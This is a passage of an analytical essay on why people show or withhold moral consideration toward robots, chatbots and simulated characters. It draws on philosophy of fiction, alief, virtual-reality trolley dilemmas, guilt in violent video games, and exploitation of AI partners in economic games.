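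The researchers then wondered whether the choice of items explained the earlier result, since a robot has little use for a pen. In a separate survey, people rated the usual items at 5.8 out of 10 for their value to humans and 1.3 for their value to robots. Nientimp and colleagues replaced them with things that people thought about equally useful to both, such as USB sticks, routers and cable organisers. Two hundred new participants, who again only read about their partners, now chose considerately for robots and humans to a similar extent. Describing the robot as having emotions and intentions made no difference.

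The positive result is less secure than it looks, because some of the apparent consideration could arise without any thought for the partner. Nientimp and colleagues compared rounds with three items, two of them alike, with rounds that had two items of each colour. A person choosing at random would take the colour that counts as considerate two-thirds of the time in the first kind of round, but only half the time in the other. The experiment with Cozmo avoided this problem by including rounds in which nobody chose afterwards, but the second experiment had no such rounds.

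If the change of items did matter, that is a problem for the mindlessness explanation. A person who follows a rule of courtesy without thinking should leave the robot a choice of pens too. Considering what a robot could use requires at least a moment's thought about what it is.

### How people talk to current chatbots

A chatbot based on a large language model gives far more social cues than computers did in 1994. It says "I", remembers what the user told it and replies in fluent prose. Yet records of actual use suggest that most people are less polite to it than to each other, so social cues alone probably don't determine how people respond.

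Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. A language model classified the user's tone as blunt in 81.5 percent of them, neutral in 11.6 percent, polite in 5.6 percent, rude in 0.9 percent and deferential in 0.4 percent. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers checked each classification scheme against their own judgement on only ten conversations, revising the instructions until all ten agreed. A label for a whole conversation may also miss an occasional "thanks". Even so, people seem to talk to Claude bluntly most of the time, and open rudeness is rare.

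People describe their own behavior quite differently. EnterpriseAM's *Why we're polite to an AI that doesn't care* reports that about 70 percent of users in a December 2024 survey by the publisher Future said they were polite to chatbots, most because it felt like the polite thing to do. The survey covered different people and different chatbots, and someone who says "please" once a week can truthfully claim to be polite. Still, the contrast is a reason to prefer records of what people typed to their own accounts of it.

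Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages that customers sent to human agents with those sent to chatbots. Messages to humans scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness and formality and 5.3 percent higher for grammar, but did not differ significantly in how informative or emotional they were. Customers were not randomly assigned to a human or a chatbot, and a language model scored the messages. Still, the result resembles what Gambino and colleagues would expect if people follow a separate script for machines, with less courtesy but similar content.

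People may also drop courtesies because they achieve nothing. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots reply quickly and obligingly whether or not the user is polite. A user may therefore be curt for convenience, without expressing any view about what the chatbot deserves. Users also vary a good deal in how polite they are. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) examined 30 conversations about cooking and found four types of user, from "hyperpolite" to "hyperefficient".

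In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) asked 1,684 people to complete two text-based tasks with a conversational AI. Participants became less polite over the session, apart from a brief rise at the start of the second task. Their politeness also fell faster than in a set of conversations between humans, although those came from a different source. Participants stayed polite for longer when a humanlike picture appeared beside the AI's messages.

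Younger people were less polite to this AI as well. But once the researchers adjusted for other differences, people who used AI every day were slightly more polite. This doesn't fit well with the view that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar. Age may matter for some reason other than experience, or people who like talking to AI may both use it more and treat it better.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026) reports an experiment on sarcasm that also suggests familiarity does not erase every habit. Petrasch and Jucks showed 327 students recordings of ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a chatbot tells a student that the cafeteria is still open. She finds the doors locked and says, in a neutral voice, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot has no information about the doors, yet participants tended to expect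 it to detect the sarcasm and apologise. People make the same mistake about human listeners. Two-thirds of the students had extensive experience with chatbots, though Petrasch and Jucks still count chatbots as an emerging technology to which CASA applies. However, misjudging what a listener knows is not a moral response, and it may reflect a general difficulty in setting aside one's own knowledge more than a social rule.

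The clearest way to separate cues from beliefs is to keep the partner the same and change only its label. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) had people work on a creative task with GPT-4, telling some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human. According to Gu and colleagues, people who thought they were talking to an AI used more demanding language and expressed less positive feeling. The language analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the label alone can affect people's manners, as it affected eye contact with a virtual character.

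Labeling a partner as an AI does not remove every social response. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness* (Kleinert, 2026) reports two experiments in which 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers with a partner by text. Humans had written some of the partner's answers in advance, and a language model had generated the others. When the researchers presented the partner as human, the model's answers made people feel closer to it in emotional conversations than the human answers did, apparently because the model's answers disclosed more. People still felt some closeness when the partner was labeled an AI, but less. They were probably less motivated to engage with an AI, and putting less effort into the conversation may partly explain why they felt less close.

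## How people can feel for what they do not believe in

Habits of courtesy can explain why someone is polite to a computer, but they do not so easily explain why people become upset about a victim they know is unreal. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since 1975, when Colin Radford asked how characters in novels and plays can move us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* presents the problem, known as the paradox of fiction, as three claims that cannot all be true:

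- People often have genuine emotions about fictional characters.
- People do not believe that fictional characters exist.
- People can have genuine emotions only about things they believe exist.

The claim that emotion requires belief comes from a theory popular in the 1970s, which held that fearing something includes believing it is dangerous. Ordinary cases support the theory. For example, someone who grieves after hearing that a friend has died should stop grieving on learning that the report was false.

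The London volunteers also responded to someone they did not believe existed. When the virtual Learner stopped answering, they typically waited 23 seconds before moving on to the shock. A theatre audience may pity a dying character without trying to intervene, but the volunteers changed what they did, so an explanation has to cover the wait as well as the feeling.

### Irrational, pretended or merely imagined

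Radford thought that all three claims were roughly right and that we are the ones who are inconsistent. He considered it natural to be moved by fiction, but wrote that it "involves us in inconsistency and so incoherence". Philosophers disagree about what he meant. He may have thought that readers believe both that a character exists and that she does not. Fabrice Teroni suggests instead that Radford was describing how emotions ought to work. On this reading, sorrow for a character ought to stop once we remember that she is fictional, but it doesn't. This avoids the contradiction, because people can fail to feel as they should. Radford was not alarmed by the inconsistency, which he compared to cheering for a sports team from the couch.

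One possible answer to the paradox is that people pity the real sufferers whom a character brings to mind. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction*, Radford thought it undeniable that the characters themselves move us. The London interviews suggest that both happen. All the volunteers told Slater and colleagues that the experience had produced negative feelings, some directly and others through the thought "what if it were real?"

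Calling a feeling irrational evaluates it without explaining it. Radford treated our responses to fiction as a brute fact of human psychology, so his view does not explain why volunteers wait longer for a Learner they can see than for one who answers in text.

Kendall Walton denies that emotions about fiction are genuine in the ordinary sense. He compares readers and film audiences to children playing make-believe, who can pretend that a baseball bat is a sword while knowing that it is a bat. In his best-known example, Charles shrieks and clutches his chair as he watches a film in which green slime oozes towards the camera. Walton argues that Charles is not really afraid, because he does not believe he is in danger. He has a "quasi" emotion, which feels like fear and has the same effects on his body, but it is true only within his game of make-believe that the slime frightens him.

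This explains why Charles stays in the cinema, since his reaction lacks the usual connections to belief and action. The explanation may also cover the London volunteers, though it seems to fit them less well because they did act. Children act in their games too, and a volunteer who waits for the Learner may be playing a teacher whose pupil has gone quiet.

A harder objection is that people do not seem to be pretending. People usually know when they have started a game of pretend, but many of the volunteers were surprised by their own reactions. Walton replies that imagining can be spontaneous and unconscious, so that it feels more like something a person watches than something they do. This answers the objection, but it leaves researchers with no obvious way to tell whether someone is pretending without noticing or not pretending at all. Stacie Friend also doubts that emotions about fiction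 differ from emotions about real things as much as Walton's account requires, since some emotions about fiction move people to act and some emotions about real things, such as admiration, do not.

Peter Lamarque and Noël Carroll instead argue that emotion doesn't require belief, only a vivid thought. Someone watching a horror film can be really terrified by the thought of a demon without believing in demons. This view fits especially well with the volunteers who asked themselves "what if it were real?" But film-goers frightened by a thought don't run away, so something else must explain why volunteers waited.

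Few philosophers think audiences believe the characters are real. Katherine Thomson-Jones points out that viewers who believed in an army of zombies would be too frightened to admire the special effects. Jake Quilty-Dunn argues more modestly that film viewers form a perceptual belief that a person is there, which conflicts with their considered belief that nobody is. Carroll objects that films do not look enough like real scenes to produce such a belief. Viewers can see scratches on the film and the edge of the screen, and they cannot look around a character to see what is behind her. In the London laboratory, however, the system tracked the volunteers' heads and redrew the scene as they moved, so Carroll's objection is much weaker for virtual reality than for cinema.

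### Alief

Similar conflicts arise without any story. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, describes visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. They believe it will hold them, yet some cling to the side. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, though they knew it was fudge and had just eaten and liked a piece of it. Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

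She calls the state behind such behaviour an alief. It is an automatic, habitual response with three linked parts: a representation of the situation, a feeling and a readiness to act. For a visitor to the Skywalk, these are a long drop, fear and an impulse to step back. Something the person sees or thinks of sets off all three together, whatever they believe.

On this account, the London volunteer believed that nobody was there but had an alief like "woman hurt, alarm, stop". The feeling came from an association, so it did not require belief. Alief also explains the wait better than a vivid thought does, because it includes preparation for action, which makes the action more likely but not certain.

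Gendler considers whether people in her examples might simply be in doubt. She argues that nobody with even slight doubts about the Skywalk's safety would step onto it. That argument is weak, since people board aircraft while accepting a small risk. Her stronger argument is that Charles does not leave the cinema thinking he was lucky that the slime stayed on the screen, as he might if he had been in doubt. By that test, some of the men in the virtual harassment study may have had doubts, because they were visibly relieved when the woman said she was unhurt. But their relief could also have been another automatic response, to seeing that she was well.

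Another of Rozin's experiments helps to distinguish alief from make-believe. An experimenter poured sugar from one container into two bottles. Participants then labelled the bottles themselves, one as "sucrose, table sugar" and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened with sugar from the second bottle. They had no reason to pretend that it contained poison, but the word "cyanide" was enough to put them off. Gendler concludes that an alief does not involve accepting anything as true, even in imagination.

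A critic could say that "alief" is just a name for a perception, a feeling and an impulse that happen to occur together. Gendler answers that the combination may be more basic than its parts, and that beliefs and desires may develop out of such associations. Albahari (2014) accepts alief as a real category but thinks it explains less than Gendler supposes. The main difficulty for experimenters is that they can describe an alief to fit almost any reaction after seeing it. They can use the concept to make predictions only if they have an independent way of knowing which associations a person has learned.

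### Explicit and implicit knowledge

Two years before Gendler's article, Slater and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction to explain their results. The volunteers knew explicitly that they were not hurting anyone. But the researchers suggest that everything the volunteers saw and heard gave them implicit knowledge that they were distressing something that resembled a human being. The Learner breathed, looked at them and showed pain right after each shock. The Experimenters behaved very seriously, and one of them was a professor. Waiting made sense only in terms of the implicit knowledge.

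"Knowledge" is an awkward word here, because the Learner was not in distress and nobody can know something false. If implicit knowledge is an unspoken belief, the proposal resembles Quilty-Dunn's and means that people do partly believe in the character. If it is a response that does not require accepting anything as true, it is much the same as an alief. Slater and colleagues presented the idea as speculation and did not test it.

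The researchers compare the volunteers with people who scream at horror films or shout at televised football matches without expecting to change what happens. Unlike those viewers, the volunteers could change what happened to the Learner, at least within the scene, by delaying or refusing to give the next shock. The researchers think this is why the volunteers waited and repeated the question.

In the interviews, the volunteers who kept reassuring themselves that nothing was happening said that this was the only way they could continue. If their account was accurate, knowing that the Learner was unreal helped them to act despite their discomfort but did not remove it.

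### Robots as depictions

People who have had practice with puppets and dolls since childhood may not need a special kind of mental state to respond to an artificial agent. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, propose that people treat a robot as a depiction of someone. They compare it to Michelangelo's *David*, which is a block of marble, a statue of a man, and David preparing to fight Goliath. A visitor can point at it and talk about any of the three without confusion. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo is likewise a machine, a likeness and a character. People who play football with Asimo use the likeness to help them imagine the character, without having to believe that the machine is someone.

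When people watch a play, they imagine themselves as unseen observers in another place. With a puppet or robot, they imagine that the character has joined them, so they can talk to it and do things with it. This account allows for action, unlike Walton's example of Charles. Clark and Fischer borrow the idea of pretence from Walton but disagree with him about emotion. In their reply to critics, *On depicting social agents* (2023), they argue that sadness about a fictional scene is real sadness, so they deny that people must believe in something to feel emotion about it.

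Part of Clark and Fischer's evidence is how quickly people change perspective. In one recording, a robot serves water to three Danish adults and says "Cheers!" in English. One of them, whom Clark and Fischer call Beth, raises her glass and says "Cheers" back. She then talks to her companions in Danish in front of the robot, which would be rude if the robot were a person. Her companions do not return the greeting. Clark and Fischer call people like Beth "players" and people who will not join in "non-players". In three studies, the share of people who returned a robot's greeting was 97, 78 and 40 percent. The robots and settings differed, so the figures do not show why people joined in, but they are evidence against the idea that everyone responds to machines automatically.

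Clark and Fischer also use their account to explain some puzzling answers from 90 children and teenagers who had spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Sixty percent said that it had feelings and 89 percent said that a person could sell it, so at least 49 percent said both. Clark and Fischer suggest that the participants were thinking of the character when they answered the question about feelings and of the machine when they answered the one about selling. But people sell dogs, which have feelings, so the two answers are inconsistent only if the participants thought of Robovie as human.

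The journal published the proposal together with commentaries, many of them critical. In *People treat social robots as real social agents*, Eng, Chi and Gray (2023) argue that the distinction between a character and its depiction has little effect when people meet the depiction in person. Visitors to a haunted house know that the werewolves are actors but still scream when one chases them down a dark corridor. The paper also cites an experiment in which participants had to switch off a robotic cat, which would erase its memories and personality. The cat pleaded with them, and some bargained with it or apologised. One said, "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!"

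Clark and Fischer reply that saying people "see" a robot as a real agent admits that it is not one. This misses the point, because the disagreement is about how people respond to robots, not what robots are. Their better reply is that their account allows for real emotions and absorption in a scene. Someone could apologise to the cat as part of the pretence or because they took it for a real agent, so the apology does not decide between the two views. The scream does not decide between them either, since people also scream at films.

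Reeves, who had proposed CASA with Nass, objected that some responses are too direct to involve any thought about how a depiction relates to what it depicts. For example, viewers of an IMAX film feel their stomachs rise when the camera flies over a mountain ridge. Clark and Fischer accept this and count such responses as part of how people experience depictions. This makes their account more believable but also harder to test, because few observations could count against an account that is consistent with both deliberate pretence and automatic reactions.

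Two other commentators, Petersen and Almor, pointed out that drivers plead with and scold cars that will not start, though a car does not depict anyone. Clark and Fischer answered that this is not social interaction, because the car does not coordinate with the driver. That answer may work for a theory of conversation, but it helps less with moral responses, since someone can feel sorry for a thing that does not respond. Friedman and Tasimi suggested that people see robots as genuine agents with limited minds and limited moral worth. Someone who held that view might show a robot a little consideration without pretending anything.

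On several of these accounts, a strong reaction to a robot is poor evidence about what the robot deserves. *A fictional dualism model of social robots* (2021) argues this explicitly. It holds that robots are tools, and that people's emotional reactions can make robots more useful but do not directly indicate that they deserve moral consideration or rights.

### When people are not certain

The London volunteers were sure nobody was there. A person talking to a current chatbot may be less sure, and in that case there may be no paradox. People can fear a burglar without being certain they heard one, and in the same way they could worry about hurting a chatbot they think might have feelings.

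Recent surveys suggest that many people do not rule out AI consciousness. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), 123 people rated how likely it was that AI could experience subjective consciousness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 11 of them, or 9 percent, chose 1, "completely unlikely". The paper concludes that a majority believe AI consciousness is possible, but the other 91 percent includes people who chose 2 and may have thought it very improbable. The sample was small, and the word "could" may have led some people to think about future systems.

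The wording of such questions matters. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked AI researchers and the public to forecast whether and when AI would develop subjective experience. Banks and Li's participants rated the AI of the day as having little capacity for experience. The results are compatible, since someone can think that a chatbot probably feels nothing without being certain. Neither result shows how many users believe that the chatbot they talk to has feelings now. Opinions may also have shifted since these surveys, as the systems have improved.

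Clark and Fischer also urge caution about surveys because respondents may be describing the character when they appear to describe the machine, or may be speaking metaphorically. Researchers once asked people to what extent various gadgets, including a torso-shaped pillow that can be programmed to give a hug, had minds of their own. Clark and Fischer expect that the same people would say no if asked whether the pillow literally had a mind of its own.

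Uncertainty can make restraint reasonable even for someone who thinks that a chatbot probably feels nothing. Let *p* be the probability that an insult would hurt it, *H* how bad the hurt would be, and *c* what the user would lose by holding back. On average, holding back does more good than harm if

*p* × *H* > *c*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the hurt must be more than a thousand times as bad as the user's loss. Even a small hurt could be enough when the user loses almost nothing by leaving out an insult, but it would have to be much worse to justify staying awake all night with a companion app.

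The argument has limits. If *H* can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny probability would justify enormous sacrifices. The user also needs some idea of which action would do harm. Someone who does not know whether deleting a chatbot would hurt it or spare it suffering cannot tell which choice is more cautious.

Uncertainty also explains people's actions better than their feelings. A person can be polite to a chatbot as a precaution and remain calm, but the London volunteers' skin conductance rose even though, for them, the chance that the Learner was suffering was effectively zero.

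### What each account predicts about the silent Learner

The accounts are easier to tell apart by what they predict. Suppose that a London volunteer reads out the question, the Learner says nothing, and the volunteer waits. The researchers could remind the volunteer that the Learner is unreal, provide practice with other silent characters, or disconnect the shock button and say so. The predictions in the table are inferences from the accounts. Only the one about losing control over the Learner is closely based on what a proponent wrote, in Slater and colleagues' comparison with film.

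| Account | Claim it gives up | After a reminder | After practice | When the button no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational feeling (Radford) | None, but "emotion requires belief" may be only a standard of reason | Little change | No clear prediction | Feeling remains, no reason to wait |
| Make-believe (Walton) | The emotion is genuine | Shorter wait if it interrupts the game | Little change while the game stays interesting | Volunteer becomes a spectator and stops waiting |
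| Vivid thought (Lamarque, Carroll) | Emotion requires belief | Little change while the thought stays vivid | Weaker feeling if the thought becomes stale | Feeling remains, no reason to wait |
| Alief (Gendler) | Emotion requires belief | Little change | Wait shortens gradually | Some hesitation remains |
| Implicit knowledge (Slater and colleagues) | People do not believe, or emotion requires belief | Discomfort remains but continuing is easier | No clear prediction | Wait disappears, some discomfort may remain |
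| Depiction (Clark and Fischer) | Emotion requires belief | Wait shortens at once, perhaps briefly | Little change | Volunteer becomes a spectator and stops waiting |
| Uncertainty | People do not believe | Shorter wait, but only for someone who had doubts | Shorter wait if practice provides evidence that nobody is hurt | No reason to wait |

The London volunteers' instructions had described the Learner as a virtual character, which was already a kind of reminder, but they still waited. We would expect this if an alief was responsible, because they already had the belief that a reminder would give them. If they were absorbed in a pretence, the timing of a reminder would matter. A reminder at the moment she fell silent could draw their attention to the screens and the software, even though they already knew she was virtual, and its effect should fade as they became absorbed again.

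The wording could matter too. Rozin's participants avoided a bottle labelled "not poison", so "she is not in pain" might strengthen an alief by mentioning pain. "This is a computer program" would avoid that risk. A volunteer who was truly uncertain should find either statement reassuring if it came from someone trustworthy.

Alief and make-believe differ more clearly in how they respond to practice. Aliefs come from experience, so enough new experience should weaken them even if the person's beliefs stay the same. Make-believe need not weaken with repetition, and people cry at films they have seen before. But practice could also teach volunteers that a silent Learner never answers, so they would stop waiting whatever they felt. The London volunteers did wait less at the next question, but by then the Learner appeared to be unconscious, so the shorter wait does not show that a single repetition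 had weakened an alief. Skin conductance would be a better measure than waiting time, because it does not depend on whether the volunteer expects a reply.

If volunteers waited to spare the Learner a shock, or to postpone something unpleasant for themselves, they should stop waiting once they know the button is disconnected. They might still feel sorry for her, as a film audience would. If an alief caused the wait, some hesitation should remain, because an alief prepares the body for action even when the action can't achieve anything. Charles grips his chair although this doesn't protect him from the slime. But people who follow the rules of conversation without thinking would also keep giving a silent partner time to reply, so waiting after the button is disconnected would not by itself show a moral response.

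## When people harm simulated characters without much guilt

The London volunteers hesitated to hurt an animated woman, but people who play violent video games kill dozens of animated characters and usually enjoy it. Most players tell interviewers that this doesn't trouble them because they know nothing is really happening. The volunteers knew that too, so either something else about games weakens the moral response, or games make it easier for people to act on that knowledge.

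### Justified and unjustified killing in video games

In *The “Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames” Model*, Hartmann argues that players intuitively treat game characters as beings with minds, even if they would say otherwise afterwards. Hurting a character for no good reason should therefore cause guilt, and games stay enjoyable because they supply reasons. Hartmann draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who described how people come to accept acts they would normally condemn. They may think the act serves a higher purpose, blame the victim, say they were following orders, avoid seeing the consequences or regard the victim as less than human. Hartmann and colleagues looked for such features in 14 top-ranked shooting games and found that the most common were distorted consequences, dehumanised enemies and moral justification.

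In one of Hartmann's experiments, participants watched a film of United Nations soldiers approaching a torture camp, then played a modified version of the shooting game *Operation Flashpoint*. Some played a UN soldier attacking the camp, and others played a paramilitary defending it. The defenders felt guiltier, particularly if they were empathetic. In another experiment, participants felt guiltier about shooting characters when they knew the characters' names, jobs and family circumstances. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues replicated the effect of justification in 2014. University at Buffalo's *‘Bad’ video game behavior increases players’ moral sensitivity* (2014), a press release about their study of 185 people, suggests that players who feel guilty become more sensitive to the moral rules they have broken.

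Both groups in the torture-camp experiment knew equally well that the soldiers were not real, so this knowledge cannot explain why one group felt guiltier. It may still have reduced guilt in both groups, but the experiment could not test this because it had no comparison with shooting real people. The film also made it obvious which side was wrong, so some defenders may have reported the guilt they thought the researchers expected.

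People can feel uneasy about game violence even when they aren't playing. In an online experiment with 313 people, Wagener and Melzer (2024, *Game Violence and Moral Distress*) found that watching a violent game clip caused more moral distress than watching a non-violent video. Reading a violent text did too, so the distress did not depend on seeing the victim.

Hartmann acknowledges other explanations for why players kill characters without guilt. Experienced players may recognise automatically that a character is not real, or concentrate so hard on winning that they see only targets. The lack of consequences may let them enjoy doing something that feels wrong. The rules of the game may also replace ordinary morality while they play. His own account assumes that players feel some concern that the game must suppress, but someone shooting zombies may never have felt any.

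An experiment by Joeckel, Bowman and Dogruel, which Hartmann describes, suggests that players switch between moral and strategic thinking. Players tended to follow a value they cared about when a choice in the game involved it, and otherwise chose the moral and immoral options about equally often. This could explain why even seasoned players objected to an airport mission in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* that involves a massacre of civilians. They had killed many characters in such games before, but this time the story had no acceptable reason for the killing.

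### Playing the same game for days

If a moral response is a learned habit, as Gendler's account of alief implies, it should weaken when people repeatedly harm characters and nothing bad happens. Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues (2017) tested this over five days in *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games' Ability to Elicit Guilt*. For the first four days, participants played versions of the same violent game, some always as a UN soldier and others always as a terrorist. On the fifth day, everyone played a new game as a terrorist.

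Players felt less guilt about the original game as the days passed. This effect carried over to a new game, which caused less guilt in people who had played as a terrorist for four days than in people who had played as a UN soldier.

Grizzard offered two explanations in a press release from the University at Buffalo (2016). Players may become numb to anything that would normally cause guilt. Or they may learn to ignore the parts of a scene that don't help them win, which changes how they see the violence without making them callous.

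The results from the fifth day are some evidence against a simple version of the second explanation. Both groups had spent four days shooting people in the same game, so both could have learned that the scenery and screams were irrelevant. If they had learned only that, they should have felt equally guilty in the new game. Something about repeatedly playing the villain seems to have mattered as well. However, the former UN soldiers had also just changed sides, and the contrast may have made them more aware of what they were doing. A group that spent the first four days on a non-violent game would have helped separate these possibilities.

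Neither explanation implies that players become indifferent to real people. HuffPost's *Media Violence and Desensitization Part 2* quotes Grizzard and colleagues warning that they had no evidence of any effect on behaviour outside games.

### Pushing a virtual man off a footbridge

The story justifies killing in a war game, while in the moral dilemmas called trolley problems, the justification is that one death prevents several others. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the standard version, a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead, and most people approve of doing so. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path, and most people disapprove.

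People respond differently to the footbridge dilemma when they face it in virtual reality than when they read about it. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers on such dilemmas, including two studies that made this comparison. In the first, 20 people stood on a virtual footbridge and had ten seconds to decide whether to use a joystick to push the man off, then stayed for five seconds to see the result. Another 20 people read about the dilemma in a questionnaire. Seventy percent of the first group pushed, but only 20 percent of the second group thought pushing was morally acceptable. In a larger repeat of the study, the figures were 63 and 10 percent.

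The review covers several variations on this comparison.

| Footbridge study | Pushed in virtual reality | Chose or approved of pushing in writing |
|---|---|---|
| First study (40 people) | 70% | 20% |
| Repeat (62 people) | 63% | 10% |
| Robotic device simulates the push, victims out of sight (40 people) | 54% | 41% |
| Participants given a placebo in a study of alcohol (48 people in all) | 75% | 25% |
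| Changed scene, pushing movement (82 people in all) | 53% | 18% |
| Virtual reality compared with text (107 people) | 43% | 31% |

People may judge by one standard and act by another. A questionnaire may make them think of social rules, while the virtual footbridge makes them think about what they can do in the next ten seconds. They may also be bad at predicting their own actions, since only 10 percent of the questionnaire group in the first study said they would push the man themselves. But if people act differently in virtual reality than in real life, those predictions could be accurate and the virtual footbridge misleading.

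A second possible explanation is that virtual reality makes the five potential victims more vivid. Someone reading the dilemma may focus on the horror of pushing a person, while someone on the virtual bridge can see what will happen if they do nothing. In the last study in the table, people in virtual reality more often explained their choice by referring to those involved, while readers more often mentioned the consequences for themselves. But when other researchers used stronger images and sounds to make the five deaths more conspicuous, participants did not push significantly more often.

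Pucci and Gagliardi also report that people pushed when they couldn't see the victims, which seems to count against vividness as an explanation. But the gap between action and judgement was only 13 percentage points in that study, compared with 50 in the first. We would expect a smaller gap if seeing the victims accounted for part of it, although the gap also narrowed because more people approved of pushing in writing.

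The third reading is that a virtual death counts for little. This sounds obvious, but it does not explain the result by itself, because the five people on the track are virtual too. Let *v* be how much one death matters to the participant, and *a* the participant's reluctance to kill someone directly. Pushing saves four more people than it kills, so the participant pushes if

4*v* > *a*.

If everything in the simulation matters only a fraction *d* as much, the participant pushes when 4*dv* > *da*. The *d* cancels out, leaving the same condition, 4*v* > *a*. Simulating the dilemma makes pushing more likely only if it reduces the reluctance to kill by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of the lives saved.

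In one study, 95 percent of choices in virtual reality sacrificed one person to save several, compared with 76 percent in text. The lack of real consequences may well make people more willing to sacrifice a simulated person. Someone who pushed a real man would face the police, the man's family and a lifetime of remembering it, while someone moving a joystick faces none of these. This could also help explain why the gap between virtual reality and text is often smaller when the dilemma involves flipping a switch instead of pushing someone, since people are less reluctant to flip the switch to begin with.

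Virtual driving experiments provide further evidence that expected consequences matter. In one with 189 people, about 70 percent were willing to sacrifice themselves when five to seven pedestrians were in danger. They may have been sincerely heroic, but dying in the simulation would not hurt them. In another study, of 15 people, no one sacrificed themselves.

Few of these results show that participants pushed without feeling bad. Their heart rates rose more than those of people who answered questionnaires, though watching a fatal collision would be more exciting than reading anyway. In another footbridge study, people in the helping professions reported less regret and were less aroused than lay participants, but the two groups made similar choices. Alcohol altered participants' empathic reactions to faces without significantly changing how often they pushed. People's feelings about a virtual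 killing therefore seem a poor guide to whether they will carry it out.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Economic games depict no violence. The participant can only take money that a partner might otherwise have had, and the partner may be a computer program with no face, voice or use for the money.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments of this kind. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or trust the second player to choose the outcome. The second player can then give both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75 percent shared with a human but only 34 percent with an AI.

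| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final decision | 43% | 22% |

In each of the first four games, participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human, so they were not simply protecting themselves from a machine they distrusted. In the Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns less than by cooperating. The difference between human and AI partners was not significant in that game, which suggests that participants did not mainly want to beat the AI. The Reciprocity game was a stricter test of gratitude, because the partner had already taken a risk for the participant's benefit and gained nothing by it. Most participants still exploited the AI, and they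 felt significantly less guilty than people who exploited a human.

Feeling little guilt about harming a program seems reasonable if it cannot suffer or spend money. More surprisingly, a third of second players in the Trust game gave up 60 cents so that a program could have points. Some may have been following a rule of fairness, and others may have wanted to think of themselves as fair.

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) had already claimed that exploiting machines causes little guilt in the title of their paper, *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. In an earlier experiment by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, reported in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, people gave more money to a human than to a computer.

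Japanese participants felt guiltier than Americans about exploiting an AI. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. On a guilt scale from 0 to 6, Americans averaged 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a human. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and felt about as guilty after exploiting a human. In the Trust game, 56 percent of Japanese second players shared with the AI and 66 percent with a human.

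The researchers describe exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, which is too strong. Their study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed between Japanese participants' treatment of AI and humans. There is better evidence, at least in the Trust game, that this difference is smaller in Japan than in the United States, possibly because people in Japan are more likely to believe that robots can have emotions. The American guilt scores may understate how differently people feel about the two kinds of partner. Two-thirds of second players exploited the AI, but only a quarter exploited a human who had trusted them, and that quarter were probably the people least prone to guilt.

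People can cooperate with AI about as often as with humans but have different motives when they refuse. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) reports that participants in a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment cooperated 52 percent of the time with humans and 49 percent with AI, which is not a significant difference. But of the participants who refused to cooperate with an AI, 40.6 percent expected it to cooperate and so were taking advantage of it, compared with 29.5 percent of those who refused to cooperate with a human. The others expected their partner to betray them.

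People also sometimes trust AI less than they trust humans. In the games in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), an AI made decisions in place of another participant. Sixty-two percent of people trusted the AI, compared with 73 percent who trusted a human, and people expected the AI to be less cooperative.

How a machine behaves also affects how people treat it. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people cooperated with fair agents based on language models as much as they did with humans, but cooperated less with selfish or altruistic agents. People may find an unconditionally generous agent easy to exploit because they lose nothing by exploiting it.

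### The price of an AI label

Most of these games involved a single partner and a choice between sharing and taking. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, instead studied 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the group had to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person, so any difference in how the players fared must have come from the labels and not from how machines behave.

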